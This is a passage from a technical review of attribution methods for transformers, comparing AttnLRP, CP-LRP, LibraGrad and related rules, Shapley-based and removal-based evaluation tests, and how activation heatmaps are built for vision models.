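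These shares add up to 5.15 rather than 8, because a bias term in the softmax rule absorbs the other 2.85. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss because a softmax over $N$ tokens outputs $1/N$ for each even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. They also report that most variants forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can become numerically unstable.

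Halving can lose relevance, and the loss compounds in deep networks. When one score far exceeds the others, the softmax rule sends almost nothing back to the scores, so nearly all of the half assigned to the weights is lost. After passing through three such heads in a row, content keeps an eighth of the relevance that CP-LRP would assign it along that route. Residual connections avoid this loss.

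For normalisation, AttnLRP also treats the divisor as a constant. Ali and colleagues introduced this rule as a practical fix, and Achtibat and colleagues derive it by expanding the function around zero instead of around the actual input.

Vision transformers get one more rule. Their attributions come out noisy, so AttnLRP replaces the standard rule for linear layers with the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive connections:

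$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\, R_j.$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose three positive inputs contribute 6, 5 and −1 to a unit with relevance 10. With γ = 1, the positive contributions double to 12 and 10, and the inputs receive relevance scores of about 5.7, 4.8 and −0.5. The rule shrinks negative shares and prevents the very large scores that arise when contributions nearly cancel.

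To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of the input from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, they instead counted how often the top-scoring token lay inside the correct answer. This assumes that the model relies only on the answer, an assumption they admit is not entirely accurate.

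| Method | ViT-B, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
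| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Higher scores are better in every column. On the vision transformer, the γ-rule accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It raises CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and sending relevance through the attention weights adds only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues say that tuning γ remains crucial for these models.

The gaps are wider in language models. The largest is for Mixtral, which uses an additional softmax to choose which feed-forward networks process each token. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap to these extra non-linear parts, so we can't use it to measure how much the attention weights contributed. The gap is three points for Flan-T5, which uses only standard attention layers.

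AttnLRP also gives scores to internal units. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic", and AttnLRP traced this prediction to a unit in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched that unit off and strongly amplified another that responds to sweets. The model then placed ice bears in a candy store. The experiment confirms that these units can change the output, but strongly amplifying units with low scores might change it too.

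The method can also take a unit's activation as its target and score the input tokens, a kind of attribution that Dreyer and colleagues lacked for vision transformers. This needs only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the rules to forecasting models in this way, computing the scores as the input times a modified gradient.

### LibraGrad

Mehri and colleagues start from the gradient rather than from LRP. Their method, LibraGrad, requires the contributions of all inputs and biases to add up to the output, and it changes the derivative of each operation that violates this. The ordinary derivative of a product of two factors has one term for each factor, and together these terms count the product twice. LibraGrad therefore multiplies the terms by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $\alpha + \beta = 1$.

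Any such pair gives the right total. LibraGrad uses one half for each term when a feed-forward layer multiplies two branches. For attention it uses zero and one, so all the credit goes to the values, as in CP-LRP. It treats the divisor in normalisation and the gate in activation functions such as SiLU as constants.

These changes correct the gradients before an attribution method uses them, so Mehri and colleagues could add them to many existing methods. They ran a deletion test on seven vision transformers. Higher scores are better, and a random ranking averages 25.4. The corrections raised the score of gradient times input from 30.7 to 45.1, and that of FullGrad+, the variant that also adds up contributions from every layer, from 40.6 to 64.2. AttnLRP scored 44.9.

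LibraGrad's average of 64.2 is far above AttnLRP's, but most of that lead comes from adding up the layers. With corrected gradients alone, its average is almost identical to AttnLRP's. The results also differ widely between models, with AttnLRP ahead by 62.2 to 51.1 on SigLIP-L and behind by 21.8 to 36.4 on FlexiViT-L.

Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal, but their tables include exceptions. On a dataset of medical X-rays, the corrections lowered the deletion score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6. They also made the GradCAM+ method worse at outlining objects on the DeiT3-H model, lowering its score from 60.3 to 46.7.

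Their measurements also weaken the case for judging a method by its total, since a method can get the total badly wrong and still rank patches better. FullGrad with LibraGrad's corrections matched the outputs exactly, as the theory requires. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues designed to conserve relevance, missed them by 216 on average, while uncorrected gradient times input missed them by 8.3. Yet CP-LRP did better on the deletion test, scoring 39.8 against 30.7.

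### Scores for position

A transformer also uses the position of each token. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier rules lose this part of the explanation. Their method treats each input as a pair of content and position, and scores the two separately.

A ViT adds a learned position vector $P$ to the patch vector $E$ before the first layer. The method divides the relevance of each entry of the sum $z = E + P$ in proportion:

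$$R(P) = \frac{P}{P + E + \varepsilon}\, R(z).$$

If the patch contributes 3 and the position 1, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 and 2. Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, the two shares always add up to the relevance of the sum. Scores read from the summed vectors therefore already include the position's share, and Ali and colleagues read theirs there when they checked their totals.

For models of this type, the combined score changes mainly at the end, when Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive values. If the patch contributes 3 and the position −1, the same 8 splits into 12 for the patch and −4 for the position, and only the 12 counts toward the final score.

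Llama and many other language models use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues therefore keep a separate position score for each layer. They assign the rotation half of the relevance that reaches each rotated query and key. Because this share is the same whether the head attended to a token for its content or its position, a position score reflects everything that reached the query and key.

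This may explain why position scores did surprisingly well on their own. On Llama 2 with film reviews, restoring tokens in order of relevance gave an area of 0.771 for position scores alone, close to AttnLRP's 0.779, and 0.796 for the combined method. On the smaller Tiny-LLaMa, position scores alone reduced a different measure of error by 51% compared with AttnLRP, while the combined method reduced it by 39%.

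The improvement depends heavily on how the scores are added up. Without the separate positive sums for each layer, the area for Llama 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, which is below AttnLRP's, so the benefit can't come only from including position.

For images, they tested three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers. When they removed the least relevant patches first, their method preserved the models' predictions better than AttnLRP, by about four points on average. When they removed the most relevant patches first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons. Its maps cover more of each object, which seems to help find patches the model can do without, but helps less reliably in finding the ones it needs most.

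### Rules for single operations

All these methods need new rules when architectures change. The software for AttnLRP, for example, uses a modified copy of each supported model. DynamicLRP, introduced in *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), avoids this by using rules for basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, from which software builds every architecture.

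The main obstacle is that some of the values the rules need aren't stored. Dividing relevance between the two terms of $a + b$ requires both values. But the derivative of a sum is 1 for each term whatever their values, so programs that compute derivatives don't store them. When DynamicLRP reaches such an operation, it creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward until it finds a stored value from which it can recompute the missing one. It then calculates the postponed division and passes the relevance along the steps it has already covered.

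DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio, several of which have no attention. This count doesn't measure the quality of the rules. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. If the terms are 6 and −1 and the relevance is 5, they receive about 4.3 and 0.7. The standard LRP rule would give them 6 and −1, so the suggested rule turns the second term from evidence against the target into weak evidence for it.

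On a ViT, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between removal curves, while integrated gradients scored 0.10. DynamicLRP ran about 60% faster but used more memory. Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax in this test, so no relevance reached the queries and keys. The result is therefore better evidence for their software and the γ-rule than for AttnLRP's treatment of attention.

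### The dispute over the cause

Achtibat and colleagues fault methods that leave out the attention weights. Mehri and colleagues fault unbalanced gradients in general, and Bakish and colleagues fault the loss of position. You and colleagues think AttnLRP's own rules for products and the softmax are a source of error. Side by side, the rules differ less than the arguments suggest:

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | LibraGrad |
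|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights times values | All to the values | Half to each | All to the values |
| Softmax | Receives nothing | Passes part to the scores | Receives nothing |
| Normalisation | Constant divisor | Constant divisor | Constant divisor |
| Activation functions such as SiLU | Ordinary derivative | Passes everything | Passes everything |
| Product of two feed-forward branches | Ordinary derivative | Half to each | Half to each |

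(The CP-LRP column gives its original form, and the positional method uses AttnLRP's rules for content.) LibraGrad and AttnLRP disagree only about attention.

Mehri and colleagues conclude that the core issue is gradient flow, not attention. Their main evidence is that LibraGrad also improves attributions in MLP-Mixer, an image model that has no attention and exchanges information between patches through feed-forward layers. But MLP-Mixer still normalises its vectors and uses smooth activation functions. The result shows that attributions can fail without attention, but not that attention is harmless. Their own results on EVA2-S got worse when they left out only the attention correction.

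Requiring correct totals doesn't determine how to treat attention either. Mehri and colleagues' theorem allows any split of a product's credit whose shares sum to one, so giving half to each factor and giving all of it to the values can both meet the requirement.

You et al. use a different criterion, implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. Equal splitting fails this test on their example of 2 × 3 × 4, because it gives scores of (6, 6, 12) if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4 and (12, 6, 6) if it computes 2 × (3 × 4).

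The order matters because the rule handles two factors at a time. Achtibat et al. derived it for any number of factors, and applying it to all three at once would give each number 8, however the network groups them. You et al. suggest a similar remedy, treating larger parts of the attention block as one unit, but they haven't developed a method. Giving all the credit to one chosen factor and none to the other two also removes the dependence on grouping.

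They then tested whether the problem appears in a trained model. They built two small networks with linear attention, which has no softmax, to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. One computes $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$. The networks share weights and always give the same output, with an accuracy of 85%.

Leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave the two networks identical scores. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and they were almost uncorrelated with the leave-one-out scores (about 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other).

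Integrated gradients passes the invariance test but agreed no better with leave-one-out, with a correlation of −0.37. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two products, so they can't be regrouped this way. The experiment shows that the product rule depends on arbitrary details of the code, but it doesn't show how much this distorts attributions in standard models.

You et al. also give two reasons to distrust the softmax rule. One is that when all scores are large and similar, the weights look flat and the slopes reveal little, even though removing a token could change the output a lot. The rule has this problem because it uses slopes. They support this objection with a test on BERT text classifiers, where skipping the softmax brought the attributions closer to leave-one-out.

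Their other reason is that a head with uniform scores averages its inputs by default, and LRP spreads relevance evenly over those inputs even if none of them matters. This argument is weaker against AttnLRP, because its softmax rule sends no relevance to the scores when they are all zero. Any even spread must then come through the values, where CP-LRP spreads relevance in the same proportions.

### What fixed attention leaves out

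Holding attention constant is also common outside LRP. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs for language models. The method replaces the feed-forward layers with a large dictionary of features trained to approximate their outputs. For a given prompt, it then freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model. This makes the computation between features linear, so each feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation times a fixed number. The graph's nodes are the features, and its links are these contributions.

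Such a graph can show that information about a beak moved to the sky token and activated a later feature, but not why the head attended to the beak instead of the wing. Some tokens affect the output only by drawing attention away from others. In the earlier example with scores of 10 and 0 and values of 0 and 1, deleting the first token raised the output from 0.00005 to 1. With attention weights held fixed, that token's contribution is exactly zero. AttnLRP does little better, because its softmax rule assigns the token's score a relevance of about −0.0002.

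Later in 2025, Anthropic extended the graphs to the attention scores in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, and with the divisors frozen, both are linear functions of the features at their tokens. Leaving out biases and reconstruction errors, the score of token $j$ for query $i$ is proportional to

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\, (W_Q d_m) \cdot (W_K d_n),$$

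where $f_m$ is the activation of feature $m$, $d_m$ is its direction, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the maps that produce queries and keys. Each term measures how much one feature at the attending token and one at the attended token raised the score together. Since the credit belongs to the pair, the method doesn't have to divide it between query and key. The terms explain a token's score but not its final weight, which the softmax sets by comparing that score with those of all the other tokens.

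## Why no test settles which attribution is right

An attribution over patches or words gives each part its own number, so it has to divide up any effect that several parts produce together. Reasonable methods divide it differently, even for functions small enough to check by hand. Anthropic's later attribution graphs, by contrast, use pairwise terms.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "bird" and 0 otherwise, and its output depends on only two patches, a beak and a wing. If it needs both patches (logical AND), removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the LOO scores are (1, 1). If either patch is enough (logical OR), removing one leaves the output at 1, so the scores are (0, 0). The AND scores add up to twice the output, and the OR scores are the same as those for a classifier that ignores both patches.

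Shapley values average over all the orders in which one could add the parts. Let $v(S)$ be the target when only the parts in the set $S$ are present, and let $n$ be the number of parts in the full set $N$. Part $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what part $i$ adds to the parts already there, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before it. For AND, the patch that comes second adds 1 and the first adds nothing, while OR reverses this. Each patch comes first in half of the orders, so each patch scores 1/2 in both cases. These scores add up correctly, but they don't show whether the classifier needs both patches or only one. An exact calculation for 196 patches would need about $10^{59}$ subsets, so methods such as SHAP estimate the values.

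Insertion and deletion tests can't choose between the two methods here. Both methods rank the patches as equal, so they produce the same curves.

Computing Shapley values also requires a rule for what the model receives when an input is missing. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common ones. The observational rule fills in missing inputs with values that fit the ones present, and the interventional rule fills them in without regard to the ones present. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, and in the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and both average zero. The observational rule gives each input half the credit, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, while the interventional rule gives all of it to $x_1$.

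Which attribution is right depends on whether we want to learn about the model or the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP all give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label. For example, suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, a second records only the noise, and a model subtracts the second from the first. The second sensor reveals nothing about the signal by itself, but the model's output depends on it. A faithful attribution has to describe the model, so it should credit the second sensor, even though that would be a mistake in an account of the data.

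One response is to score inputs in groups instead of individually. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this and proves that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. In the AND example, the beak and wing would share a score of 1. Scoring groups also requires a way to determine which patches belong together.

### Attention and additive scores

Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because the attention weights in each head sum to one. An additive model gives each token a weight that may depend on its position, then adds up the weights. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* proves that a transformer can't compute such a sum for texts of every length up to its limit, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

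The proof uses texts that repeat one word. For "perfect perfect perfect", an attention head averages three identical value vectors and gets the same vector as for "perfect" alone. The same happens in every later layer, so repeating the word never changes the output. An additive model would have to add the weight of "perfect" each time it appears.

The proof leaves out position vectors, which could in principle let a model count the words. The paper therefore also reports experiments with unmodified transformers, trained on artificial texts that averaged about 15 words and had labels that followed an additive rule. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant across test texts that repeated "perfect" different numbers of times. Small ReLU networks, by contrast, learned the rule well.

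This result is weaker for images. The proof applies when the experimenter drops tokens, which shortens the sequence. If the experimenter paints over patches instead, a ViT still receives the same number of tokens, and a head with equal attention weights computes a sum divided by a fixed number. The proof doesn't exclude additive behaviour in that case.

The paper proposes describing each token by two scores, in a model called SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model). The value $v$ is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance $s$ determines its weight next to other tokens:

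$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

$F$ is the log odds of the positive class. Suppose "great" has value 3 and "the" has value 1, and the importance scores give them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Together they produce 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. Removing "the" gives "great" all the weight and raises the output to 3, so the LOO score of "the" is −0.5. But "the" alone produces +1, and a single score can't represent both effects.

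SLALOM predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than its closest competitor when up to ten random words were removed from a review. This advantage almost disappears in a deletion test, where lower scores are better. Averaged over three language models, SLALOM and SHAP both scored 0.032, and LRP scored 0.041. On GPT-2, SHAP scored 0.042 and SLALOM scored 0.050. A deletion test uses only the order of a method's attribution scores, so a method can predict the size of each effect much better without doing better on the test.

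### Different behaviour behind the same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on what a user can infer from an attribution about how changing one input would affect the output, for example whether the output would rise or fall.

A one-input example shows the difficulty. Suppose two models each receive an input of 2, and the baseline is 0. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The second model's output also starts at 0, but it rises to 2 halfway, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling beyond it. Any method whose scores sum to the change in output from the baseline must give the input a score of 1 in both models, even though increasing the input slightly raises the first output and lowers the second.

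The theorem extends this to many inputs under four conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores sum to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline.
- It is also linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about.
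- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition.

Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule for deciding between two kinds of behaviour from the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip. Any such rule's worst-case probabilities of being right, one for each kind, sum to at most one, which is a coin flip's total.

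The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients because they are complete and linear. It doesn't cover LOO, which isn't complete, as the AND example shows, or AttnLRP, which loses relevance in the softmax. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which correctly measures the effect of very small changes.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem also occurs on average in a simple family of functions, $ax^n - x$ with random $a$. For a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of these functions.

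They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input. Gradients and other local methods could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image networks were convolutional, and each test changed a single pixel by up to a tenth of its range, so these results are weaker evidence about patches in a ViT.

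### Removing part of an image

If we can't learn how a model behaves from scores alone, the obvious alternative is to run it with parts of the input removed. We then have to decide what to give the model in their place.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues compared how a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a small ViT respond when parts of an image are removed. They blacked out 16 × 16 patches for the ResNet, because a convolution can't skip part of an image, and dropped the corresponding tokens for the ViT. On a picture of a flatworm, the ResNet's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Over many images, its predictions shifted towards classes such as mazes and cartons. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions had little to do with the picture. Jain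 and colleagues call this missingness bias. The ViT usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class.

The bias also affects tests of attributions. LIME scores image regions by switching them on and off and fitting a simple model to the outputs. Jain and colleagues removed the top-scoring regions and counted how often the prediction changed. On the ResNet, LIME's scores did no better than random ones. On the ViT, the prediction changed most often with the scores computed for that model, followed by those from a ViT trained with a different random seed. Random scores and scores from the ResNet had little effect.

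Retraining the ResNet on images with half the patches missing made the test informative again, but it also produced a different model from the one we wanted to explain. The same retraining hardly changed the results for the ViT.

The main comparison changes both the architecture and the way patches are removed, so dropping tokens may not account for all of the improvement. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which ViTs handled large masked areas better than convolutional networks did. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gave further examples in which ViTs with dropped tokens still predicted the right class and a ResNet-50 failed on the masked image. These examples agree with the main comparison but don't separate the effects of architecture and removal method.

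A patch's LOO score also depends on whether its token is dropped or blanked, and even the sign can change. In the earlier example of a sky token attending to a beak and a wing, dropping the beak token lowered the output by 4.7 and dropping the wing token raised it by 0.75. If a blank patch instead kept its attention weight but had value 0, the output would fall by 7 for the beak and by 1 for the wing. CP-LRP's scores for this head match the blanking results exactly.

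Removing words from a text creates inputs unlike those a model saw in training. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried a gentler method, which randomly sets entries of each token's vector to zero in proportion to the token's score. They compared real attributions with random ones on four text tasks and counted how often each test rated the real one higher. A standard test that removes the top-ranked words did so in only 39% of comparisons, and the gentler version did so in 53%. The tests count any rise in probability as zero, so ties may explain part of the low figures. The comparison also assumes that the real attributions are better than random ones, which is what such tests are meant to establish.

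The two tests also ranked the attribution methods differently. DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, came first under the gentler test and near the bottom under the standard one.

### Conflicting results on BERT

You et al. directly compared LOO with the removal curves. They scored the words in film reviews for two BERT classifiers, one trained on the short texts of SST and the other on the longer reviews of IMDB. They first measured how well each method's scores correlated with LOO. Then they removed words in both orders, as Achtibat et al. had done, and measured the gap between the two curves.

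| Method | SST: correlation with LOO | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation with LOO | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Higher is better in every column. On SST, CP-LRP, which holds attention fixed, agrees much better with LOO than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has the larger gap. The methods also rank differently on the two curves behind the gap. When You and colleagues removed the most relevant words first, the average output was lowest with AttnLRP (0.05, against 0.22 for CP-LRP and 0.33 for LOO), so AttnLRP was best at finding words whose joint removal changes the prediction. When they removed the least relevant words first, LOO preserved the output best (1.11, against 1.00 for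 CP-LRP and 0.88 for AttnLRP), so it was best at finding words the model doesn't need.

On IMDB, LOO's gap is less than half of CP-LRP's. LOO measures removal directly, but only one word at a time. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", which add 8 to the output whether one or both are present, and "nice", which adds 1. With all three words the output is 9. Removing "superb" or "wonderful" alone changes nothing, so each has a LOO score of 0, though its Shapley value is 4. "Nice" gets 1 from both methods.

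| Words removed, most relevant first | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|
| By LOO: nice, superb, wonderful | 9, 8, 8, 0 | 6.8 |
| By Shapley: superb, wonderful, nice | 9, 9, 1, 0 | 4.8 |

A smaller area is better here, so LOO loses a deletion test even though all its scores are correct. This is more likely on IMDB than on SST because long reviews often repeat their verdict.

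The experiment also put LOO at a disadvantage. To save computation on IMDB, You and colleagues removed 16 neighbouring tokens at a time when they drew the curves but computed LOO for single tokens, so LOO never measured the joint effect of the 16 tokens in a block. We therefore can't tell from its low score how much of the problem comes from repetition across a review.

The two measures can move in opposite directions when the method barely changes. You and colleagues started from AttnLRP and held the attention weights constant in only the last two of BERT's twelve layers. On IMDB, the correlation with LOO fell from 0.25 to 0.20, while the gap grew from 6.36 to 6.67. On SST, holding the weights constant in every layer except the first gave a gap of 0.98. Holding them constant in the first layer too lowered the gap to 0.79, which is CP-LRP's score. That one layer changed the gap by almost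 five times as much as the choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, so AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 is weak evidence that its rules are better.

The SST correlations support You and colleagues' objection to AttnLRP's softmax rule if LOO is the right reference. For someone who cares about removing many words at once, the SST gaps give the objection little support and the IMDB gaps give it moderate support.

A single measure can also hide such differences. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed about equally well overall, but SHAP was better at finding words that lowered the target, while integrated gradients was better at finding words that raised it.

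### The same output by another route

A map that passes a removal test may still give the wrong reason for a prediction. A classifier that recognises a bird from its beak in the full image may recognise it from its wing once a mask covers the beak. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting, where the output recovers through internal features that didn't support the original prediction.

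To find out how far this can go, they optimised maps directly for the insertion test. Their procedure adjusts a series of nested masks, which blend each pixel with a replacement colour, to maximise the class score at several mask sizes. On ResNet-50, the resulting maps reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best of eleven standard methods.

To find the internal channels that supported the prediction on the full image, Zhang and McMillan then switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. When they repeated the insertion test with these channels off, the optimised maps kept 82% of their score, whereas most standard methods kept between 38% and 46%. In another convolutional network, VGG16, switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference. The optimised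 maps' high insertion scores therefore came mostly from channels that the original prediction didn't need.

They also ran the procedure on a completely black image, which contained nothing to explain. The mask could still create a pattern because the replacement colour wasn't black. For DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the procedure produced the requested class in 99.5% of 999 attempts.

A filter reduced this to 0.1% by blocking any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the full image. The filtered maps scored 0.609 for insertion on real images, compared with 0.844 without the filter and 0.518 for AttnLRP.

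The evidence of rerouting is weaker for the transformer, DeiT-Small, than for the convolutional networks. For DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan masked the patch tokens that supported the prediction instead of switching off channels. The optimised maps kept 45% of their insertion score, but AttnLRP kept 47% without being optimised for the test. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that this version of the test separates methods poorly. Their case for DeiT-Small rests on the black images and on activations in the last attention layer. Those activations differed more from the full image's activations with the optimised maps than with any other method they tested.

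Masking an image always changes a network's internal activations, and no threshold is given for how large a change makes an explanation wrong. Standard methods don't train on the insertion test, so there is little reason to expect them to exploit it as much as methods that do. But their insertion scores can't show that they avoid rerouting. The same caution applies to insertion tests that target an SAE feature's activation.

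On DeiT-Small, the insertion and deletion tests also ranked ordinary methods differently. SLOC, a recent method, beat AttnLRP on insertion (0.596 to 0.518), but AttnLRP did much better on deletion (0.061 to 0.175, where lower is better).

### What the tests can rule out

Removal tests can still expose a bad ranking. On IMDB, integrated gradients had a negative gap, meaning that removing the words it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest. Jain and colleagues' test on the ViT also ruled out the scores taken from the ResNet as an explanation of the ViT, because they worked little better than random scores.

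Removal can also refute a claim about a single patch. If an attribution gives a patch a score near zero, but the prediction changes whenever we drop, blur or recolour that patch alone, then the prediction depended on it. When removing a patch has no effect, other patches may carry the same information, so we also have to remove it together with others before we can conclude that it was irrelevant.

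Some checks don't require removing anything. Zhang and McMillan applied one to their own maps, replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. If a map still looks the same afterwards, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Their maps passed because they gradually lost the shape of the object.

For a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times instead of using an attribution. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted probability of disease, one can vary the watermark and record the output. This takes one run per change and answers the question only for the changes tried. It works equally well for testing whether the patch under a bright spot in an internal feature's heatmap affected that feature's activation.

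## How activation heatmaps are made and used in place of attributions

Tools for vision transformers make activation heatmaps in the same few steps, which researchers first developed for convolutional networks. In those networks, the position of an active unit is fairly good evidence of which pixels activated it.

### From a feature to a highlighted region

Take a ViT with 224 × 224 images and 16 × 16 patches, and choose one SAE feature at one layer. (A single unit of the network works the same way.)

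The researcher runs a large set of images through the model and looks for those that activate the feature most. To rank the images, the researcher reduces each image's 196 patch activations to one number, such as the maximum or the mean. Ranking by the mean can favour images in which the feature is faint but widespread. For example, an image with activation 0.5 at every patch has a higher mean than one with activation 10 at five patches and 0 at the rest (0.5 against about 0.26), even though its maximum is lower.

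For each top image, the researcher arranges the 196 activations in a 14 × 14 grid, in the order in which the patches entered the sequence. If the class token is number 0, token 100 is in the eighth row and second column, so its activation goes over the square that starts 112 pixels from the top of the image and 16 from the left. The researcher puts it there only because the token started out with the content of those pixels. The class token has no place in the grid, so the heatmap omits its activation, even if the feature is most active there.

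The next step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually by interpolation. Suppose two neighbouring patches, with centres 16 pixels apart, have activations 10 and 2. Interpolation gives the point halfway between them a value of 6, which the model never computed. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) cautions that any smooth gradient in such an overlay probably comes from the enlargement.

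A threshold then selects the region to show. Keeping the top 5% of pixels in each image always leaves about 2,500 pixels, the area of ten patches, even when the feature is barely active. A threshold fixed across the dataset can leave an image with no region. Finally, the tool darkens everything outside the region or crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains it. If two bright patches are in opposite corners, that rectangle is the whole image.

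### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used this procedure in *Network Dissection* to find which units of a convolutional network respond to things people have words for. They assembled a dataset, Broden, in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel.

For each unit, Network Dissection found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. On the 13 × 13 grid of the last convolutional layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, that averages less than one position per image. The paper then enlarged each activation map and compared the region above this level with the labelled region for every concept. The score is intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, with both counts added up over the dataset. A unit counted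 as a detector if it scored above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share eight.

Human raters also judged the labels by looking at 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and deciding whether a phrase described most of them. Among units in the last convolutional layer that raters had found interpretable, they accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

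Bau and colleagues point out that their method needs only a forward pass, with no training or backpropagation. It also suited their question of whether a unit's active region coincides with, say, a lamp, because they could check this directly on an activation map without knowing which pixels had activated the unit.

Earlier work had measured how well position indicates those pixels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the images that most activated each unit and covered small squares of them, one at a time, producing about 5,000 altered copies of every image. They recorded how much covering each square changed the unit's activation, centred the resulting maps on the position where the unit was most active, and averaged them.

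A region of 195 × 195 pixels can influence a unit at the last pooling layer. The region that mattered in practice averaged 72 pixels on a side in a network trained on scenes and 70 in one trained on objects, about an eighth of the possible area. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives a theoretical reason for this by proving that, in many cases, a pixel's influence falls off with distance from the centre of the region, following a bell curve.

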